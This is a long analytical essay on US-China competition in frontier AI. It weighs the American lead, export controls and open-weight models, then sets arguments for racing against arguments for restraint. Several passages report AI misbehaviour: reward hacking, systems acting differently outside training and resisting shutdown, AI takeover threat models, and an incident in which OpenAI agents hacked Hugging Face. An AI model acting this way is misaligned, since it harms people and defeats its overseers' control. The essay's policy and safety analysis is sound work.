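# US-China Competition in Frontier AI: Is the American Lead Eroding, and What Does Racing Do to Safety Standards?

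## Who is competing, and what counts as a lead or a safety standard

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems. American companies have led for years, and Chinese companies are now thought to be months behind. Both governments treat AI as a source of national strength, and officials in both have warned of its dangers. The two main questions are whether the American lead is eroding and how competition over that lead affects safety, meaning how carefully companies test their systems, what they hold back, and what rules governments will impose on companies they also want to see win.

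An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training on text, code and images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The date matters because rankings can change within months. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026. By mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), it ranked ninth because American companies had released newer models.

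### The companies

Three American companies compete for the lead in frontier AI. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models, but theirs are usually slightly less capable.

The Chinese field is harder to define. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of companies with competitive models, many with unlikely origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has the Qwen family, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes one of the strongest video generators. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a large model in June 2026. Gul thinks this breadth is a strength because one company's failure would not remove China from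 the frontier. Gul also thinks that no single Chinese firm may ever overtake the Americans on every measure. The point about resilience is fair, but breadth matters less to anyone who wants to know where the single most capable system is, because having many nearly-as-good models does not give China a better one.

Most American frontier models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, while most of the strong Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the top four models on a leading index were closed and the next four were open. American exceptions include OpenAI, which published open weights in August 2025, and Amazon, which did so on December 1, 2026, with a model called Ergo.

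Officials and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", as the Beijing government did in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), a notice about Kimi K3, but the terms differ. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, so that others can study or reproduce them. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the full recipe for its data. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more specialised chips. In practice, running it takes a company, university or government with a data centre, or somebody who rents space in one.

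### Chips, copying and safeguards

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. American companies can buy the best chips in enormous numbers, but Chinese companies mostly cannot because of export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI technology abroad. The footnotes of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's launch announcement, show this shortage. For one benchmark whose official setting calls for Nvidia's H100 chip, Moonshot used the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits. Still, smugglers have supplied Chinese firms with restricted chips, and Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese ones.

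Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) points out that AI labs everywhere do some of it. The dispute is about scale. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of sending their models huge numbers of queries to extract advanced reasoning, and Beijing calls the accusation baseless. If the companies are right, Chinese labs could not sustain some of their progress without continued access to American models.

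Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or from acting harmfully itself. Anthropic, for example, currently offers the same underlying model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and everyone can use it. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for Mythos.

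A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters or retrain it to stop refusing requests. The remaining safeguard is to make the model itself less able to do harm. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing hacking material from the training data before it released the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

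### Four things "the lead" can mean

Most headlines concern the best model that the public can use. Analysts often express the gap as a lag, the time between an American model reaching a score and the first Chinese (or open-weight) model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model at about three months on December 3, 2026. Any such figure depends on the test used. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and in November two American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2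 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee. A lead on the index therefore does not reliably mean a similar lead in useful work.

Developers also have models that the public cannot use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it judged the model too disruptive for wider release, then released a version for everyone less than three months later. During those months, a ranking of public models understated what the leading American company could do. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models, and this applies to Chinese labs too. Because outsiders cannot test unreleased models, they know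 least about the gap between the best American and Chinese ones.

Computing capacity is a third kind of lead. A country's supply of chips, data centres and electricity limits how many experiments its companies can run, how many large models they can train and how many customers they can serve. This can matter even between labs with equally good ideas. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October model as its July model with much more compute spent on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its main body of data. Export controls target computing capacity directly, and the quality of Chinese models only through it.

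A lead can also be measured by use, at home and abroad. DW considers China ahead on price and deployment, with Chinese models used across the country's businesses, government services and consumer devices. In late 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. Some foreign customers have responded to the lower prices. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models, which first appeared in 2025, took nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within twelve months. This is weak evidence about worldwide use, because OpenRouter is only one marketplace and its customers, who can switch models easily, are probably more sensitive to price than most.

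Which of these matters depends on what a person is worried about. Someone who fears a sudden military or scientific advantage should care about the strongest model in existence, released or not, and about the compute to run many copies of it. Someone who asks whose technology other countries will build on should look at price and use. The United States could be ahead on the first and behind on the second, so people who disagree about "the lead" can both be right if they mean different things by it.

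### Three things "safety standards" can mean

Some safety standards are company practices, such as the tests a developer runs before a release, the safeguards it adds, and the customers it turns away. Examples are Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos and Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data. These practices can tighten or loosen quickly because companies set the rules themselves and can relax them when a competitor gets close.

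Some safety standards are legally binding. Since August 2023, China has required providers of many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In the United States, states have acted before Congress. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Technical standards are documents in which experts agree on how to measure or manage something. The International Organization for Standardization published one for managing AI systems in December 2023. Standards are voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them, but they can then shape products in countries that had no part in writing them. NIST, the US standards agency, handles most of this work in the United States and also houses the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards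 and Innovation (CAISI).

The distinction matters because two common claims about the race use "standards" differently. People who want America to lead so that it can "set the standards" mostly mean technical standards and the products that carry them abroad, while those who say that racing "lowers standards" mostly mean company practice, and sometimes governments' willingness to legislate. A country could write the world's technical standards even as its companies cut their testing short.

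### From the 2017 plan to the models of November 2026

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US response with the most lasting effect came on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. ChatGPT was released less than eight weeks later, so the US government chose its main tool for holding back this kind of system in China before most people had used one.

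The American lead looked comfortable for two years, until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 was an open-weight model that was cheaper than similar American ones. Alarmed investors sold American technology shares, which lost about $1 trillion in value.

The next shock was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a screen. In a broader ranking of text, it had finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship at a price 40% lower. These results are strong evidence about price and front-end coding, but Moonshot wrote in its announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6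 Sol overall.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, came closer. That day the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other American models at 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time an open-weight model, or one soon to be open-weight, had scored so highly against the frontier. The weights were released on November 4. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. These two were the strongest public models in the world at the start of December 2026.

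The Americans pulled ahead again, as they had after K3, and few people expect the contest to end there. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press in September that the gap was "narrow and fragile". People who accept that description disagree about what to do. Some favor moving faster and guarding chips more closely, because a few months of extra testing could hand first place to China. Others want limits that bind both countries, since neither has much room to be careful alone when the margin is so thin. Axios wrote in July that the US faces a dilemma, because tougher safety rules could slow American labs just as China speeds up, while looser oversight could let dangerous capabilities out. China has worries of its own. In September its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and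 exploit weaknesses in software.

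## The case that the United States must stay ahead to set the rules

Many people in Washington and in the American AI industry think the United States has to widen the gap with China. They disagree about a good deal else, but their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will give decisive economic and military power to the country that has the best of it.
2. The leading country will supply the chips, data centres and models that others build on, and so will largely write the rules for using them.
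3. China's authoritarian government would write worse rules than a democracy would.
4. So the United States must keep its lead.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the main official statement of this case. In it, three of President Trump's advisers compare AI to the space race and predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". One of them, David Sacks, told reporters that America must win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

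Two people from the industry worked out the reasoning in more detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since argued for American leadership in several essays. Anthropic has a financial interest in this argument, because tighter chip controls would hold back some of its cheapest rivals.

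### Why a lead might be decisive

Aschenbrenner's argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest people. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years older. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If so, a country one to three years ahead would have an advantage like the coalition's, perhaps enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used.

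The war shows what a gap of decades can do, but the argument also requires that AI would open such a gap in a year or two, and the war is not evidence of that. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows how much friction would slow the process down.

Amodei compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines 100 million of them, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on making drones. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His earlier *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) says that if China obtains millions of advanced chips, both countries will have such systems, and China might pull ahead overall by putting more talent and money into military uses. If China cannot get the chips, the United States and its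 allies will have these systems alone, at least for a while, and their lead might last because AI can help build better AI.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, is more restrained about winning. The company warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects the contest to continue. It also gives a more immediate example of military advantage. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to use a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. This is the most solid of the military arguments because it doesn't depend on superintelligence, and even a few months of exclusive access to such a tool would be very useful to any intelligence service.

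### How a lead would turn into rules

The White House expects to gain influence through the market. It wants to export what it calls the full AI technology stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance. It warns that countries unable to get American systems will come to depend on America's rivals.

Anthropic similarly worries about the cheap end of the market. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread widely, especially in poorer countries, and run Chinese models that are second-tier but good enough. Beijing gains influence over those markets even though American models are still better. Anthropic considers capability the most important part of the competition but concedes that faster adoption and low prices could outweigh a capability deficit.

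Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would let the United States set the rules through bargaining power rather than through its customers. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on weapons, and backed the deal with its military power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he says, it could offer China a similar deal, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs in return for safety norms and limits on proliferation.

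Selling chips and models can spread technical standards, but a non-proliferation deal would set rules that bind governments. The United States could do very well at spreading standards without gaining the leverage it needs for such a deal.

### Why it would matter who leads

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His company, Anthropic, worries most about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic thinks powerful AI could remove that limit. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

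Aschenbrenner adds that such a government might never fall. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but a perfectly obedient robot army would not rebel. He says he does not know which values are right, and he prefers democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes.

The same reasoning gives people cause to worry about the American government, and Amodei accepts this. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his central demand is for democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In June 2026 he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and closing the loophole that lets officials buy Americans' personal data in bulk. On this view, American leadership is worth having only while American institutions restrain the people who control the technology.

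The White House has a different view of American values. It wants AI to protect free speech and avoid "ideological bias", and it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. It also wants CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Supporters of American leadership want Americans to write the rules but have not agreed on what those rules should be.

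### Lead by removing rules

The White House argues that the American lead comes from private companies moving fast, so regulation threatens it. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. The Action Plan then told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also told them to consider withholding AI-related funds from states with burdensome AI laws, though not from states with "prudent" ones. The Action Plan quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation could paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

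The White House pairs its case for staying ahead with safety measures. It wants CAISI to work with developers on testing frontier models for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also require institutions that receive federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers. And it gives a safety reason for staying ahead, which is that the dangers testers find in American models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. If the United States fell behind, it would lose that warning.

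The argument is weakest on how much the rules would slow developers. A test that delays a release by two weeks has a very different effect from a licence that takes a year, and a general complaint about red tape does not distinguish between them.

### Lead in order to afford caution

Amodei, by contrast, thinks a lead would give America time to work on safety. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, neither could slow down without falling behind. Game theorists have modeled this trade-off.

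Aschenbrenner had made the same argument the year before. He wrote that with a two-month lead, America would have no margin for safety and would rush ahead out of fear. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that time, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Anthropic's paper puts the achievable lead at 12 to 24 months and calls it "breathing room" for democracies.

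Amodei thinks a country can get such a margin either by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by slowing its rival down. He favors export controls because they widen the gap without using up the time the gap is supposed to provide. He told ChinaTalk he was unsure this would work and that it might be futile.

A lead over China does not by itself let an American company slow down, because its American competitors may be only weeks behind. Amodei's solution is legislation, which can bind all the American companies at once, though nothing can bind the United States and China in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. Outside testers would examine the largest models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons,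 loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model if it posed unacceptable risks.

The two camps therefore recommend opposite domestic policies, though both believe China will jump ahead if America slows itself down. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who say this are "absolutely correct". He wants to make it possible for America to slow down without being overtaken, whereas the White House wanted to avoid slowing down. Amodei has since welcomed a recent executive order from President Trump as a small step towards a larger government role, so the two positions may now be closer.

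The present gap makes Amodei's plan hard to carry out. If the best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months, as Raschka estimated, a six-month delay would be twice as long as the American lead. The lead may be longer if unreleased American models are counted. A company with a long lead might also use it to build new products instead of improving safety, which is another reason this version of the argument depends on a law.

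Some people who are more worried about AI than Amodei accept only part of his case. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about export controls but thinks that treating China so openly as an adversary makes a good outcome less likely.

### Chips, exports and open models

Both camps want to keep advanced chips from China. The White House proposed using location checks on chips to catch smuggling, restricting the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines, and pressing allies to adopt the same controls, using tariffs if necessary. Anthropic also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which American export law does not prevent, and wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale distillation of American models is illegal.

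Practice has been looser than either text suggests. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later check of the 2024 forecasts, finds that commercial deals and relaxed export controls do not fit the security-minded response Aschenbrenner expected. There is also a serious argument for selling chips to China. Nvidia says that each restriction creates more customers for Huawei, and the White House reasons similarly that allies will buy from a rival if America does not supply them. Amodei replies that he expects China to take 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips, but thinks the critical period will come by 2030 at the latest.

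Anthropic supports the administration's programme to promote American AI abroad, but Amodei criticises treating AI as ordinary trade policy. He wants a coalition whose members share chips, coordinate safety testing, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met its standards, so access to the technology would be a reward for accepting the rules. The White House also attaches security requirements to its export deals, but it says it wants as many countries as possible to use American systems.

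The White House and Amodei also differ on open-weight models. The White House encourages them, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. Amodei told ChinaTalk that weak open models are harmless, but that he does not want China to get a very powerful model, whether by stealing it or because an American company published it.

### What would have to be true

The case depends on several claims about the world:

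- AI will become powerful enough to shift the balance between countries before China can make competitive chips in large numbers.
- A lead of months or a few years will bring lasting advantages before the follower catches up.
- Chips are the main thing holding Chinese labs back. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024. He thought China might make adequate chips at scale, build power stations faster than America and steal the key algorithms, so he put the security of American labs first.
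- Countries that adopt the leader's technology will also accept its rules.
- For the White House's version, safety rules slow American companies enough to endanger the lead. For Amodei's, a longer lead makes companies and governments more careful.

Kimi K3 made this reasoning harder to defend in July 2026, two months after Anthropic published its scenarios. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Washington had to decide how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get more of the world to use American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

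The possible responses conflict with each other. As Axios pointed out, restrictions on Chinese models could protect American companies at home but lose them users abroad. K3's low price also strengthened the commercial argument for spreading American technology quickly, which is hard to reconcile with tighter control over who can use the best models.

Supporters of chip controls could attribute K3 to smuggled chips and the distillation of American models. Amodei reasoned similarly in January 2025, when he wrote that DeepSeek's progress made export controls more important. That may be right, but it means supporters can cite a wide gap as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening. To tell whether the controls are working, policymakers need separate evidence of how many restricted chips Chinese labs obtained and how much they gained from distillation.

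## The case that racing is the greater danger

Opponents of racing mostly agree with Aschenbrenner and Amodei about how powerful AI could become, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, rushing to build it before China does is more dangerous than the outcome the race is meant to prevent.

Three papers make this case. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race could start a war between great powers, produce a system nobody can control, or give the winners too much power over everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum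 and Dung (October 2026) also warn of war and loss of control, but their third danger is defeat, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States.

Katzke and Futerman criticise a race to superintelligence, which they distinguish from the more common view in Washington that the United States should keep a broad technological advantage over China. Their criticism applies fully to Aschenbrenner's plan, but hardly at all to the White House's programme for selling chips and models abroad.

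### Losing control of a system built in a hurry

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for results, but a reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues add that developers can see what a system does but know little about why, so a system that behaves well in training might behave differently elsewhere. Such a system could be dangerous without being hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch the system off.

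Some of this has already happened on a small scale. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Benton blames competition, which he says pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. The incident shows that developers do not fully control their current agents. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, and by itself it doesn't show that a slower company would have avoided the problem.

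The argument against racing holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as haste makes it more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how haste could do so, using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, which is the most capable system it could handle safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable system it has built. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Testing can show that the frontier is nearing the edge, but the results are useless if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

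Faster development also leaves less time for safety research. If racing makes development twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one arrives.

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with the research, so slower AI progress could mean slower safety progress too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but point out that much of the work is political. Better models will not make a legislature deliberate much faster, or by themselves persuade the loser of a race not to start a war. They admit that nobody knows how much research the technical problems will take, so they think it unwise to choose a strategy that works only if those problems turn out to be fairly easy.

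### Why a rival might strike first

Nuclear weapons keep the peace between great powers because each can retaliate after an attack. The lead Aschenbrenner describes might take away that ability, and Katzke and Futerman ask how it would look from Beijing or Moscow. A government that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the AI system was finished. It might gamble that a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, would not bring nuclear retaliation.

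They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide the project. But it would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which foreign intelligence services could notice.
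- China might hold back because it thought it could win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

Spying makes the problem worse. If Chinese agents can steal the research, as Soviet agents did from the Manhattan Project, the American lead disappears. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would strike. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like a harmless computing project. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack becomes more likely if a rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

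They also describe less deliberate routes to war. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Faster, more automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. These routes are more plausible than a planned strike on a data centre because they require only confusion and fear.

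### Power in the hands of the winner

Even if the United States won the race, avoided a war and kept the AI system under control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country would have over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people. Racing increases this risk because a project that has to be fast and secret leaves little room for public debate or oversight by Congress.

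Alignment research would not solve this, because people who want to seize power could use an obedient system to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and successful alignment would remove only one of them, a takeover by AI with goals of its own. It would not by itself prevent deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, or a gradual handover of decisions to machines because those who refuse cannot compete.

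Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that an American-led world would be better than one led by China or Russia, if the United States stays democratic. They disagree with him about whether it would stay democratic. The legal limits that Amodei proposes for AI at home would help only if they took effect before the race ended.

### How the argument for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman's central claim is that the two assumptions needed to make racing look rational also make it self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and will act to protect their own survival.

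If both are true, rivals have a reason to attack. The advantage also has to come from a sudden jump in capability, because other countries could catch up or interfere if progress were gradual. But a sudden jump gives developers the least time to check that their methods of control still work. A system that could defeat any foreign army could also be used to defeat any domestic opposition.

If the assumptions are false, the dangers shrink, but so does the reward for winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the assumptions may well be false, because a small lead might bring no decisive advantage and a large one would be hard to keep while rivals can distil models or steal their weights. This weakens the warning about war, since a state does not need to attack a rival that cannot dominate it. The warning still applies only because a government might wrongly believe that the advantage exists.

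Both papers then use game theory to ask whether a race is inevitable. Many supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. The critics see a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a score for the country concerned:

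| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the critics' revisions | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row racing always scores higher. In the bottom row a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the one-in-three figure is illustrative. But it shows why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

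Holding back becomes the better choice only when the critics raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because they expect large benefits from cooperation. Their other two revisions lower the score for a mutual race, because of the dangers, and the score for racing alone, because the winner might not dominate. With only those two changes, holding back together and racing alone both score 3, so a cautious government would still race in case its rival did. Someone who expects little from cooperation with Beijing could therefore accept every warning in the paper and still want to race.

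*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In an older model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman examine how competition affects the care developers take.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that fear of sabotage could prevent a race. They predict that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone, because they would be in danger whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. According to Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the three expect countries to respond with cyberattacks on data centres, or even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.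 If every government knows this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The plan requires governments to detect a dangerous project in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines the assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt AI progress at some level before smarter systems follow. Governments can see large data centres, but not the better algorithms that reduce the computing power a project needs over time. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI development rather than stop it permanently.

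Nobody knows where the line would be, either. AI improves a little with every model, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, so two governments could easily disagree about which model goes too far. Deterrence works only if leaders on both sides already believe that crossing the line would bring an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to act against a racing rival. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that national security officials will understand what is at stake.

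Another danger is escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors see missile strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage and cyberattacks. But AI companies will probably improve their security, partly with the help of AI. If hackers can no longer get in, missiles may be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of bad intelligence.

Doubts about whether a nuclear power would attack another's data centres weaken the warning that racing leads to war, but they weaken MAIM just as much, because it relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether governments should try deterrence, which they think might buy time for an agreement or create so much hostility that an agreement becomes impossible.

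### If only one country stops

Supporters of an American lead reply that if the United States stops alone, it only hands the lead to China. If China continues, the world still faces most of the risk from a hasty project, and the United States has lost its influence over how that project goes. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this argument. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, leading to either Chinese dominance or loss of control. If the United States fears those two outcomes equally, it will build superintelligence because that looks less risky.

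The critics concede that in a trust dilemma, the best response to a rival who races is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. But they think such certainty is unrealistic, because each side's behaviour affects the other's. An American crash programme would persuade Beijing that it needed one too, while restraint, together with an offer of a deal, would make a Chinese programme less likely. The two governments could therefore lower the 20% in Katzke and Futerman's example.

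This is a strong argument against starting a race. It is much less useful to a government that already has good evidence of a rival's secret project. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the race among American companies.

Rendall and colleagues point out that one side can take some useful steps alone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Washington could share solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason.

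### Treaties, pauses and resignations

Katzke and Futerman want a treaty that covers only projects to build superintelligence, because they think broader controls on AI would fail. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if governments cannot agree on limits.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, also wants international agreements. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on September 23, 2026, called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft, and for developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to release. He said the race was "not a law of nature" but a result of companies' choices. Three weeks later, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua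 Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

Others want development to stop, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause on the largest training runs in March 2023. That same month Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. His proposal answers the objection to stopping alone, but it carries much the same risk of escalation as MAIM.

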